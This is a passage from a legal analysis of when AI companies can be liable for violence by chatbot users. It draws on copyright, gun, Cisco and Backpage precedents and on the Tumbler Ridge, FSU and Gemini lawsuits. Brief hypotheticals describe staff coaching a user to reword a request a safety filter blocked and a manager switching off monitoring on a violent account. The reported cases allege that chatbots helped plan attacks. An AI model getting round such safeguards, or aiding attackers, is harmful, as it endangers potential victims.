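- *Inducement.* The provider actively encouraged infringement. In *Grokster* (2005) the Court held that a jury could find two file-sharing companies liable because they had promoted their software as a tool for copying music illegally.
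- *Tailoring.* The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. In *Sony* (1984) the Court protected the maker of the Betamax video recorder, because people could lawfully use it to record a programme and watch it later.

Cox had discouraged infringement, though weakly, and the internet has many lawful uses. So the 163,148 notices did not make Cox liable, because they could prove only what it knew.

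Before this change, appeals courts had for more than 50 years held a company liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it, according to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026).

### Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had limited liability more than the ordinary law of aiding and abetting does. In *Grokster*, the Court had said that the Betamax decision was never meant to rule out "rules of fault-based liability derived from the common law". Sotomayor wanted to apply those rules, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge.

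Her example was someone who gives another person a gun, knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. A court could find that the giver intentionally aided the shooting, even if the giver did not want it to happen. But under the majority's rule, an internet provider is not liable even if it signs up a customer who says a rival cut him off for years of piracy.

She also argued that the majority had made a 1998 statute pointless. The statute protects internet providers from liability if they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, and she argued that providers no longer need that protection. Thomas replied that the statute creates defenses, not liability, and that it bars courts from holding it against a provider that it failed to qualify for those defenses.

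Thomas's reply is a reasonable reading of the statute. Sotomayor has the better argument about precedent, because Thomas relied on *Grokster* for his two routes to liability but did not mention the passage that left room for others.

She still voted for Cox because a notice identified an internet connection, not the person using it. If Cox received three notices about a family's house, it would know that someone there was likely to infringe again, but not whether it was the son or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of its connections serve whole universities and hospitals.

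An AI company usually knows more than Cox did. Several people may share a chatbot account, but the company has what the user typed, which may include what the user plans to do. Under Sotomayor's reasoning, an AI company that had read a user's plan would therefore be in a worse position than Cox was, while under Thomas's rule its position would be the same.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The allegations against Cisco, an American network equipment maker, are much worse than those against Cox or the gun manufacturers. The plaintiffs belong to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese Communist Party outlawed in 1999. They say that the Party wanted a surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to find the movement's members, but that Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it.

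According to the complaint, Cisco campaigned for the contract. Its chief executive met China's president, its internal files repeated Party propaganda calling Falun Gong members "viruses", and its brochures advertised its technology as useful for the crackdown. Engineers in the United States allegedly built a system that identified individual members by their internet activity, and the authorities used it to arrest and torture thousands. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

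The victims sued Cisco in 2011 under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in US courts over certain violations of international law. The courts of appeals had to decide whether a company that aids such a violation must want it to happen or need only know about it. In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that knowledge is enough, as the Eleventh Circuit had, and let the case go ahead.

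Cisco asked the Supreme Court to decide that question and two others, but the Court agreed to review only the other two (*Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I*, 2026). It then held by six votes to three that judges may not create any new kinds of claim under the 1789 statute (*Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, 2026). Justice Barrett reasoned that this power belongs to Congress and that such suits interfere with foreign policy. The Court also threw out one plaintiff's claim against two Cisco executives under a 1991 statute on torture, because that statute does not mention aiding.

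So the company that allegedly did most to help its customer's wrongdoing won without any ruling on its state of mind. The Court's reasoning does not weaken claims under JASTA, in which Congress expressly made aiders liable, but JASTA covers only victims of attacks by designated groups. Suppose an AI company knowingly customised a model so that a foreign police force could find dissidents to torture. After *Cisco*, the dissidents could not sue the company for aiding torture under either statute at issue in that case, and would need to rely on another law. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) adds that companies may pay less to settle such claims.

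### Backpage and FedEx

Criminal cases against suppliers depend on similar facts. The prosecution of Backpage, the classified-ads site, was the stronger of the two described earlier because staff allegedly edited advertisements for prostitution and coached the advertisers. Even so, prosecutors struggled to prove that individual managers were guilty.

The indictment contained 100 counts and alleged a 14-year conspiracy, according to Law Street Media's *New Trial to Proceed in Criminal Case Against Backpage.com Operators*. The first trial, in 2021, ended in a mistrial after two days of testimony. At the second, according to the judge's later order in *USA v. Lacey*, the jury acquitted two defendants, Andrew Padilla and Joye Vaught, of all charges. It convicted John Brunst, the former chief financial officer, of conspiracy and money laundering, but acquitted him of all 50 separate charges of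 facilitating prostitution.

In April 2024 the judge set aside more counts for lack of evidence: 50 against the co-founder Michael Lacey, 18 against Brunst and 10 against Scott Spear, a former executive vice president. Brown (2024), a critic of the prosecution, takes this as a sign of how little substance the case had. Spear received a ten-year sentence. In Cohen Williams' *CW prepares to argue appeal raising matters of first impression* (2025), his lawyers say he had never seen the ads or known they existed.

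A prosecutor would probably have a good case against AI company staff who coached a violent user, and the company could be guilty too. But the prosecutor would need separate evidence against a finance director who saw only the revenue.

By the prosecutors' account, FedEx had been warned about the illegal pharmacies at least as clearly as Direct Sales was warned about its doctors. But a delivery company that carries a pharmacy's parcels along with everyone else's is much less involved in its customer's business than a wholesaler that pushes its customers to order more.

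Prosecutors dropped the FedEx case during the trial, so the court never ruled on whether warnings are enough to make a supplier liable. A later prosecutor could bring similar charges, but would have reason to look for something more than warnings.

### The Justice Department on neutral tools

On August 21, 2025, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told a cryptocurrency conference in Wyoming that the law should not punish "developers of neutral tools, with no criminal intent" for what others do with them. Quoting this statement would do little to help an AI company's defense.

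*DOJ Official Addresses DeFi Platform Developer Liability Under Money Transmission Statute* (Fallon, McNeily and colleagues, 2025) explains that Galeotti was talking about one crime, running an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The Justice Department said it would stop bringing that charge against people who write software for decentralized trading platforms. According to Mondaq, the promise covers only software that is truly decentralized, lets users deal directly with each other, and gives nobody else custody or control of their assets. The department is still pursuing people who knowingly facilitate crime.

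The company that runs a chatbot does not fit this description, because every request passes through its computers and it can close an account whenever it likes. A developer that publishes a model's weights and has no further contact with its users fits better. But the speech only described how the department means to use its discretion and did not change what section 2339A or 2339B requires.

### What turns knowledge into participation

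The table sets out what each supplier knew, or allegedly knew, and what it did beyond selling its normal product.

| Supplier | Knowledge | Conduct beyond ordinary supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Sales | One doctor was buying about 300 times the usual amount | Discounts and high-pressure selling | Conviction upheld |
| Grokster | Users were mostly infringing copyright | Promoted the software for that use | A jury could find it liable |
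| Backpage | Advertisers were selling sex (alleged) | Edited ads and coached advertisers (alleged) | Mixed verdicts |
| Cisco | Police would use the system to hunt Falun Gong (alleged) | Designed it for that purpose (alleged) | Claim barred for other reasons |
| Gun manufacturers | Some dealers sold to traffickers | None | Suit barred |
| Cox | Which connections people had used to infringe | None | $1 billion verdict reversed |
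| FedEx | Illegal pharmacies were using it (alleged) | Kept shipping after arrests (alleged) | Charges dropped |

Four kinds of conduct recur in the stronger cases. For an AI company, they might look like this:

- *Tailoring.* Engineers train a model on a militia's own manuals so that it can answer fighters' questions.
- *Coaching.* A user tells support staff that he wants to attack a synagogue, and they show him how to reword the request that the safety filter blocked.
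- *Special treatment.* The safety team reports an account for planning violence, and a sales manager has the monitoring on it switched off.
- *Dependence on unlawful business.* A small firm sells access to a model with its refusals removed, and most of its subscribers come from a forum for would-be attackers.

These facts matter because a seller who is merely indifferent would not bother to do these things.

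Dependence is the weakest of the four on its own, because it gives a company a motive for wanting the crimes to continue but does not show that the company helped. In *Grokster*, the companies' reliance on heavy use supported other evidence that they had tried to attract people who wanted to infringe. Dependence will rarely matter for a large AI company, because violent users bring in a negligible share of its revenue.

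Tailoring a product counts towards liability only if the company adapts it to the crime. AI companies routinely customise models for business clients, some of whom will turn out to be criminals. The gun manufacturers chose designs that cartels liked, but Kagan did not think this made them accomplices, since millions of law-abiding people liked those designs too.

Under these cases, a company that never adopts a safeguard is also less likely to be liable than one that removes it for a particular customer. Kagan did not hold it against the gun manufacturers that their serial numbers could be filed off. The case would have been much stronger against a manufacturer that made a batch of guns without serial numbers for a dealer it knew was breaking the law. Similarly, an AI company with no monitoring is harder to sue for aiding than one that turns off its monitoring for a customer it knows is violent.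 This may be a sensible way to identify accomplices, but it does little to encourage safeguards, which is one reason victims also sue for negligence.

### Can a copyright rule decide a case about a killing?

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he will shoot his former colleagues on Friday and asks for help planning it. An employee reads the conversation, believes him, and leaves the account open. When the victims' families sue, the company cites *Cox*, arguing that its model has many lawful uses and that the company never encouraged anyone to kill.

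If the rule in *Cox* applied, the company would probably win. But the same rule would probably protect the man in Sotomayor's example, because a gun also has lawful uses and he never urged anyone to fire it. Courts are unlikely to accept that result. It would also be odd coming from Thomas, who doubted in *Taamneh* that a man who lends a gun to a murderer should be excused.

There are good legal reasons not to extend the *Cox* rule beyond copyright. Thomas reasoned that because the Copyright Act does not mention liability for helping others to infringe, the Court was "loath to expand" it. JASTA does mention liability for helping others, and prosecutors who use sections 2339A and 2339B do not need the law of aiding. *Cox* also has nothing to do with negligence or product liability, where the families accuse the company of its own wrong.

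The facts also differ. Thomas stressed that internet providers know little about what their customers do and cannot directly control it, but the company that runs a chatbot can read each request and refuse it.

The company's best reply is that the principle is not limited to copyright. Thomas quoted a 1911 decision, *Kalem*, which held that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of the buyer's unlawful plans is not enough. That idea came from cases about selling liquor, and the court said it was applying principles "recognized in every part of the law". Ochoa expects defendants in trademark cases to try the same argument. The argument should carry some weight where the company knew only that some of its users were violent. But *Kalem* was about an indifferent seller of an ordinary article, and the common law has usually expected more of people who know that a customer is about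 to kill someone.

*Smith & Wesson* is a bigger obstacle for the families than *Cox*, because Kagan was applying the general law of aiding and relied heavily on *Taamneh*. If an aider must always want the crime to succeed, an employee who merely left the account open has probably not aided it. But Kagan was interpreting the federal criminal statute on aiding, which the gun law incorporates, not JASTA or state law. Jackson noted in a separate opinion that the manufacturers' practices might still amount to aiding under other statutes or the common law.

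The D.C. Circuit did not apply Hand's formula to JASTA in the drug makers' case. If the Supreme Court hears the companies' appeal, it could decide whether the formula also applies to JASTA, a terrorism statute that uses the word "knowingly".

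## What do the shooting lawsuits against OpenAI say the company knew?

Cox and the gun manufacturers knew little about the individuals who misused their products. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI over two shootings say it knew, or should have known, much more. After an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, victims' families alleged that OpenAI staff had read the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT eight months earlier and wanted to call the police. After an attack at Florida State University (FSU), a victim's widow alleged that OpenAI should have worked out the gunman's plan from his questions. No court has decided whether either account is true.

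### What OpenAI saw before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then shot dead five students and a teacher at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School and killed herself. The attack wounded 27 others, according to the B.C. government (2026).

OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Lawyers for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar gravely injured, say the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account, but Van Rootselaar opened a second one and kept using ChatGPT. The company says it learned of the second account only after the shooting.

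Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has also said it considered alerting the police but did not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not doing so. The two sides disagree about how the company made that decision.

| Point in dispute | What the plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| How serious the conversations were | Reviewers found a credible threat of gun violence against real people | They did not meet its threshold for calling the police |
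| What the reviewers wanted | To alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) | It considered a referral |
| Who decided against it | Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Lehane was not involved |
| Why | To protect the company's image | Politics and public relations played no part |

The allegation about Lehane is the weakest part of the families' account so far. Their lawyers make it "on information and belief", meaning they think it is true but cannot yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. He was less specific about whether the investigators had recommended calling the police. OpenAI admits that it considered doing so, so somebody there quite plausibly proposed it.

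The dispute over OpenAI's threshold for calling the police may come down to the word "imminent". *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the families' American lawyers, Edelson PC, quotes OpenAI's test as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The families say reviewers found the threat credible. But a reviewer could have believed in June 2025 that Van Rootselaar was serious about killing people without seeing any sign that she would do it soon. OpenAI also told the *Globe and Mail* that calling the police too often could distress young people when officers turn up unannounced.

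Outsiders can't judge how alarming the conversations were, because OpenAI has not published them. Niki Sharma, B.C.'s attorney general, says the company refused to give them to the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). If the lawsuits go ahead, the plaintiffs can demand the conversations and any notes the reviewers made.

### Why Canadians are suing in California

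Gebala's parents sued in the B.C. Supreme Court in March, alleging that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan an attack. On April 29 seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. One of the suits accused the company of negligence for not reporting the shooter, according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued in the same court on September 2. That brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

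The province filed its own suit in the same court on September 21. Its lawyers allege that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" and that OpenAI's leaders rejected their review team's advice to make it. They also say that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its protections were inadequate and unenforced.

Damages are one reason to sue in California. iPhone in Canada's *Tumbler Ridge Families Sue OpenAI in California Over Shooter Warnings* (2026) explains that in B.C. the estates of murdered children cannot sue for damages, and that awards for pain and suffering are capped at about C$470,000. The largest punitive award in Canadian history is C$1.5 million.

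In mid-September OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in B.C. (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers said the case involves the province's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and that the witnesses and records are there. The list suggests OpenAI may also try to share the blame with people who dealt with Van Rootselaar in person.

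OpenAI is right that much of the evidence about her life is in B.C., but the evidence about what the company knew comes from its own chat records, internal messages and staff. Sharma also says the company decided in the United States not to call the police. Where the case is heard could also affect what evidence is allowed. B.C.'s Apology Act bars plaintiffs from using an apology to prove fault, while a federal court in California would probably let them show Altman's apology to a jury.

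There was no report of a ruling on the motions by early December 2026.

### The questions before the FSU shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman opened fire with a handgun at Florida State University in Tallahassee. He killed Robert Morales, the university's dining director, and Tiru Chabba, a visiting food-service executive. Six others were wounded. Phoenix Ikner, a student, is accused of the shooting.

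Prosecutors say that Ikner asked ChatGPT about guns and ammunition, and that it advised him where and when on campus he would find the most people (Fortune, 2026). The shooting began shortly before lunch near the Student Union, which has food and shops.

Vandana Joshi, Chabba's widow, sued in federal court in Florida on May 10, 2026. According to CyberScoop, her lawyers argue that Ikner's questions, taken together, showed that he might be planning an attack, perhaps at FSU. LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) quotes their claim that OpenAI "should have realized" that his inputs would lead to mass casualties. This is a negligence theory, and Joshi can win on it even if nobody at OpenAI read what Ikner wrote.

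Joshi has also said publicly that "OpenAI knew this would happen", because it had happened before. Knowledge about users in general can support a claim that OpenAI designed its product carelessly, but it does not show that the company knew anything about Ikner.

OpenAI denies any wrongdoing. Its spokesman said that ChatGPT gave "factual responses" with information widely available online and did not encourage illegal activity, according to PBS. The public availability of the information is a good argument that ChatGPT's help made little difference, but it does not rebut the claim about what OpenAI should have noticed. A student's question about when a building is busiest is not alarming by itself, but it may be after a series of questions about guns.

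The FSU shooting could also matter in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because it happened two months before OpenAI flagged Van Rootselaar's account. If the company knew in June 2025 that Ikner had been a user, the families can argue that its reviewers had a recent reason to take such conversations seriously.

### Thirty-eight flags at Google

Joel Gavalas sued Google in 2026 over the suicide of his son Jonathan, a Florida man. He alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, drew Jonathan into a delusion and sent him, armed, to a place near Miami's airport to stage an attack, which never took place. He also alleges that Google's automated systems flagged the account 38 times and that nobody at the company stepped in. Google says that Gemini told Jonathan it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

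If the allegations against both companies are true, Google's systems detected far more than OpenAI's did in Ikner's case, but Google's staff knew less than OpenAI's reviewers knew about Van Rootselaar. The law is unsettled on whether flags that no person reads amount to knowledge.

### Did OpenAI have a duty to warn anyone?

A company is liable for negligence only if it had a duty to take care. People generally have no duty to control what someone else does or to warn likely victims. For example, if a customer tells a hardware shopkeeper that he is going to burgle a house, she can refuse to serve him without calling the police.

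The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he would kill a young woman whom the psychologist could easily have identified. Campus police briefly detained the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that when therapists determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient is a serious danger to someone, they must take reasonable steps to protect that person, which can include calling the police.

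A therapist's knowledge helps determine whether the therapist has a duty. The Tumbler Ridge families allege that reviewers concluded Van Rootselaar was dangerous, while Joshi argues only that OpenAI should have concluded the same about Ikner.

OpenAI has strong replies. A therapist meets patients, is trained to judge them and sees perhaps a few dozen a week, while OpenAI's reviewers read text from strangers. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court also refused to extend the duty to threats without an identifiable victim. A county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The court held that the county did not have to warn anyone.

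The content of Van Rootselaar's conversations could therefore be decisive. The case looks more like *Tarasoff* if she named her school, and more like *Thompson* if she wrote about shootings in general.

The plaintiffs don't need to show a special relationship, like a therapist's with a patient, if OpenAI's own conduct created the danger. In 1975 the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had teenagers racing around Los Angeles to find a disc jockey. Two of them forced another driver off the road and killed him. The station owed him a duty of care because it had encouraged the race. The families can make a similar argument if ChatGPT's answers encouraged or equipped Van Rootselaar, but it would be much weaker if the model mostly refused. Outsiders can't check which happened. OpenAI would also dispute that the answers count as its own conduct.

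Florida courts say that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" owes a duty to the people in it, which helps Joshi. But a Florida appeals court refused in 1991 to make psychiatrists warn people whom their patients might hurt, partly because violence is hard to predict. OpenAI can argue that if a psychiatrist who talks to a patient every week can't be expected to foresee violence, the company could hardly have foreseen this attack from a list of questions.

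Canadian judges would probably compare OpenAI to a bar. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 2006 that people who host parties at home usually owe no duty to strangers injured on the road by a drunk guest. Bars do owe that duty, partly because they can monitor how much customers drink and they make money from serving them. OpenAI also monitors its users and makes money from its service. But a bar sees a customer get drunk minutes before he drives, whereas OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar eight months before the attack.

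Lee (2026), in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, says the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles. That seems right, although the argument that OpenAI should have called the police would be much stronger if, as alleged, the staff it paid to judge threats had recommended doing so.

### What each claim requires

Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* lists negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment among Joshi's claims. The Tumbler Ridge families sue mainly for failure to notify the police and for aiding and abetting.

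"Failure to warn" can mean two things in these cases. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that OpenAI did not warn the police about a user. In product liability law, the term means that a company did not warn people about its product's dangers, as when a drug maker leaves a side effect off the label.

| Claim | Mental state required | Alleged fact that would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | None, but the company must have failed to take reasonable care | Tumbler Ridge: leaders rejected advice to call the police. FSU: the questions together pointed to a plan |
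| Negligent entrustment | Knew, or had reason to know, that this user was likely to be dangerous | FSU: the same questions |
| Product defect | None under strict liability | FSU: ChatGPT lacked adequate safety systems |
| Failure to warn about the product | The danger was known or knowable | FSU: OpenAI knew that its models could give harmful answers |
| Aiding and abetting, civil | Usually actual knowledge of the wrong, along with substantial help | Tumbler Ridge: reviewers found a credible threat |
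| Aiding and abetting, criminal | Wanting the crime to succeed | FSU: no public allegation clearly supplies it |

Aiding and abetting is the hardest of the civil claims, even in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because of the order of events. Suppose a hardware shopkeeper hears a customer talk about burgling houses and bans him from the shop. Eight months later he comes back in disguise, and she sells him a crowbar. She knew he was dangerous and she helped him, but she did not know it was him when she sold the crowbar.

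OpenAI can say the same about Van Rootselaar's second account. The families could reply that the company should have recognised her, perhaps from a reused email address or phone. But that would show carelessness, not knowledge, unless OpenAI suspected who she was and avoided checking. The families could also argue that OpenAI's silence after June helped her, but in *Taamneh* the Supreme Court was reluctant to treat a failure to act as assistance. A negligence claim avoids this problem because the alleged wrong is the decision not to call the police, which leaders allegedly made when they knew of the threat.

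By closing the first account, OpenAI gave itself a good defense to aiding and abetting, but not to negligence.

A company's mental state can also affect how much it has to pay. California allows punitive damages if there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety, which is close to recklessness. A company is liable for punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent did the act, authorised it or approved it afterwards. This probably explains why the families' lawyers accuse Lehane and Altman personally. If a mid-level reviewer misjudged the conversations, the families could still win compensation for negligence, but they would probably get no punitive damages.

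The Antiterrorism Act does not fit these shootings because nobody has linked either one to a designated terrorist group. Nobody appears to have sued a company under the act over a generative AI model, so no court has yet had to apply the Supreme Court's *Taamneh* decision, which interpreted the act, to a chatbot in such a suit.

### Florida's criminal investigation

On April 21, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) explains the legal basis. Anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime may count as a principal, as guilty as the person who commits it, if someone commits or attempts the crime. An employee who knew what Ikner was planning, wanted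 him to succeed and told him when the Student Union was busiest would be guilty of murder.

Florida's standard jury instructions require a helper to have consciously intended the crime to happen. A person who gave Ikner the same answers without realising what he was planning would therefore not be guilty of murder, although Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". A prosecutor would need evidence about the mental state behind the answers as well as the answers.

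ChatGPT is not a legal person, so prosecutors would have to find that intent in somebody at OpenAI. The developers who trained the model had presumably never heard of Ikner. If no employee read his conversations before the shooting, it is hard to see who there could have wanted his attack to succeed. Prosecutors could show that executives knew some users would ask for help with violence, but such general knowledge did not make the gun manufacturers accomplices in *Smith & Wesson*. Florida's courts don't have to follow that case on their own criminal law, but its reasoning would help OpenAI.

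The subpoena suggests that prosecutors are interested in OpenAI's policies and the people who worked there. They asked for its rules and training materials from March 2024 to April 17, 2026, on users who threaten others or themselves and on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for organization charts and lists of ChatGPT employees on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting.

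For the shooting itself, the published list includes only OpenAI's public statements and media. It omits internal records about Ikner's account, such as flags or reviewers' notes, which would be the best evidence that someone knew about him. Prosecutors may have sought these separately.

A policy can show what OpenAI thought its staff should do. If the policy required staff to report users who seemed to be planning attacks and someone ignored that rule, this would help prove negligence, and perhaps recklessness, but it would not show that anyone wanted students to die. Prosecutors might therefore have a better chance with a manslaughter charge, which in Florida can be based on "culpable negligence", a reckless disregard for human life.

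The state has an easier task in its separate civil suit, filed on June 1. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* describes it as the first suit by a state against OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged failings. Florida accuses the company of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous and of aiding and abetting mass shooters. The state can rely on what OpenAI knew about its product for the first accusation, but for the second it faces much the same problem as the criminal prosecutors, though with a lower burden of proof. In late September, Uthmeier asked for an injunction in the civil case to stop OpenAI's development, according to WFSU's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026).

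Uthmeier has also proposed a law that would create criminal penalties for corporations when their chatbots "engage in crimes" (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). Depending on its wording, such a law could let prosecutors avoid the problem of intent. The proposal suggests that he doubts the present law is enough, although he could want a clearer statute and still think the current one applies. As of early December, there were no reports that Florida had charged OpenAI.

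## Is a chatbot's answer the company's own act?

A chatbot's answer is probably the company's own act when the company runs the model itself. Twitter won in *Taamneh* partly because the Islamic State wrote the posts and Twitter only failed to remove them. An AI company can't make that argument about an answer that its own computers composed for one user. This difference matters more in suits for negligence or defective design than in suits for aiding an attack, where the victims must still prove what the company knew. If the answer is the company's own act, the company could also lose the protection that section 230 gives websites for their users' posts.

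### Hosting and answering

Suppose a man wants to know how to get into a synagogue without passing the guard. If he asks on a social network, another user may reply, and the network only carries the message. If he asks a chatbot, the provider's computers write the reply and send it to him alone, though the chatbot could have refused. If he then attacked the synagogue, the victims' lawyers would call the reply active help to an individual, like advice from a shop assistant.

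The company would reply that it gives everyone the same model under the same rules, and that this man got a different answer only because he asked a different question. No employee chose the words or saw them. In some copyright cases, courts have treated software's automatic response to a request as the user's act. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley cite these cases in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) but expect courts to treat designing and running a chatbot as the company's own act, even if nobody there decides how to answer a particular prompt.

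The two sides are partly talking about different things. Suppose a burglar copies a stolen key on a hardware shop's self-service machine. The shop has done something for him, because its machine made the key, but it did not knowingly help with a burglary, because nobody there knew the key was stolen. Similarly, treating all users alike is a good defense for an AI company accused of *knowingly* helping an attacker, but it does not show that the company did nothing.

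Courts rarely hold people responsible for failing to stop a crime, partly because a bystander has not made the victim any worse off. A provider whose model worked out an attacker's route past a guard may have done so. Courts are also reluctant because many people could have done more to prevent any given crime, but only one company produced the chatbot's answer. The worry in *Taamneh* about burdening ordinary communications companies applies to AI better than these two reasons do, but an AI company can refuse a single request, while a phone company can hardly block one sentence of a call.

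The justices in *Taamneh* also described the platforms' recommendation algorithms as "agnostic" about content. Chatbots are not agnostic, because companies train them to treat a request for a bomb recipe differently from a request for a cake recipe. But this training also gives the company a decent defense. If the model answered a question that the company had trained it to refuse, the company tried to prevent the help and its safeguard failed, which looks like carelessness at worst.

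The argument that the answer is the company's act is much weaker against a developer that publishes its model's weights, because the attacker's own computer generates the answer, perhaps two years after the developer last had anything to do with the model. The argument is also irrelevant to some claims against companies that run chatbots. The Tumbler Ridge families mainly complain that OpenAI did not call the police, which is a failure to act regardless of who wrote ChatGPT's answers.

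### Section 230

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user defames a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. The protection does not cover content that the service is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing. In 2008, for example, the Ninth Circuit held that a flatmate-finding site could be liable for requiring users to state their sex and sexual orientation, because it had contributed materially to the alleged discrimination.

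Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, so it would be no defense to a charge of material support. It can bar a civil suit by victims, however. In 2019 the Second Circuit relied on it to reject Antiterrorism Act claims against Facebook over Hamas's use of the site.

Henderson and colleagues argue that a chatbot's protection should depend on how it produces its answers:

- *Quoting.* A system that only reproduces passages from existing pages resembles a search engine, and courts have protected the snippets that search engines show.
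- *Retrieving and paraphrasing.* A system that looks up sources and combines them is harder to classify, because it may add claims that none of the sources made.
- *Writing new text.* An ordinary chatbot is unlikely to have protection for what it generates.

If a chatbot quotes a student union's opening hours from the university's website, the university provided the information. But if the chatbot works out from several sources when the building will be most crowded, the conclusion is arguably its own.

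Some defenders of broader protection say that a model merely "remixes" what other people wrote in its training data. A reply published in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, says this argument should fail if the information never existed before the chatbot produced it. That seems right, and it would also cover a chatbot's plan for attacking a particular building. In the Florida State University (FSU) case, the widow's lawyers argue that section 230 does not apply because ChatGPT itself generates the content, according to Law Commentary.

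### What courts and Congress have done about it

The most useful rulings so far are about advertising. In *Bouck* and *Suddeth*, investors who lost money on Chinese penny stocks sued Meta over fraudulent ads on its platforms. The *Bouck* plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false statements, while the *Suddeth* plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. According to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, Judge Richard Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth* under section 230 on March 24, 2026, but refused to apply it in *Bouck*. He accepted that the tool needed "inspiration from the scammers", but thought the resulting language was still Meta's creation.

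Seeborg also let the *Bouck* plaintiffs claim negligence without showing a special relationship, because Meta had allegedly done more than "sit idle". If courts took the same view of chatbots, OpenAI would lose one of its main arguments in the shooting cases, at least on claims about what ChatGPT told the attackers. It could still argue that it had no duty to call the police.

*Bouck* is a weak precedent. Seeborg dismissed the case in June, holding that federal securities law barred it. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) also notes that Seeborg's March ruling came before any facts had been proved and does not bind other courts.

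According to the law firm Katten, a company that creates unlawful content may be directly liable even without knowledge or intent. For instance, a company that publishes a false advertisement can break federal advertising law without intending to. If a company only contributes to unlawful content, its role is like aiding and abetting, so the plaintiff must prove knowledge or intent.

An AI company whose chatbot helps an attacker is in a different position from Meta. A fraudulent ad is itself the wrong, but when a chatbot describes a synagogue's entrances to an attacker, the wrong is the attack. Treating the company as the creator of the answer would remove its section 230 defense, but it would not make the company an attacker.

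Crowell & Moring, another law firm, cites *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a federal judge in California held that a platform keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate posts. That decision is about removing other people's content, so it would not help a chatbot provider much.

Some companies seem to doubt that section 230 covers chatbots. Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters, did not use it as a defense in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. An expert told Fortune (2025) that this was a kind of acknowledgment that the defense was probably not valid. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the statute to generative AI at the start of a case. Blavin has direct experience with the issue because he represented Character.AI. No appeals court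 appears to have decided whether section 230 covers a chatbot's answers.

Much of section 230's value lies in ending lawsuits early. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Nguyen (2026) dismissed Meta's appeals against rulings that had denied it section 230 protection, so companies in the Ninth Circuit must now normally wait until the end of a case to appeal such rulings. Techdirt's *Section 230* calls this a "huge deal". An AI company that loses its section 230 argument at the start may have to hand over its chat logs and internal messages before any higher court considers the argument.

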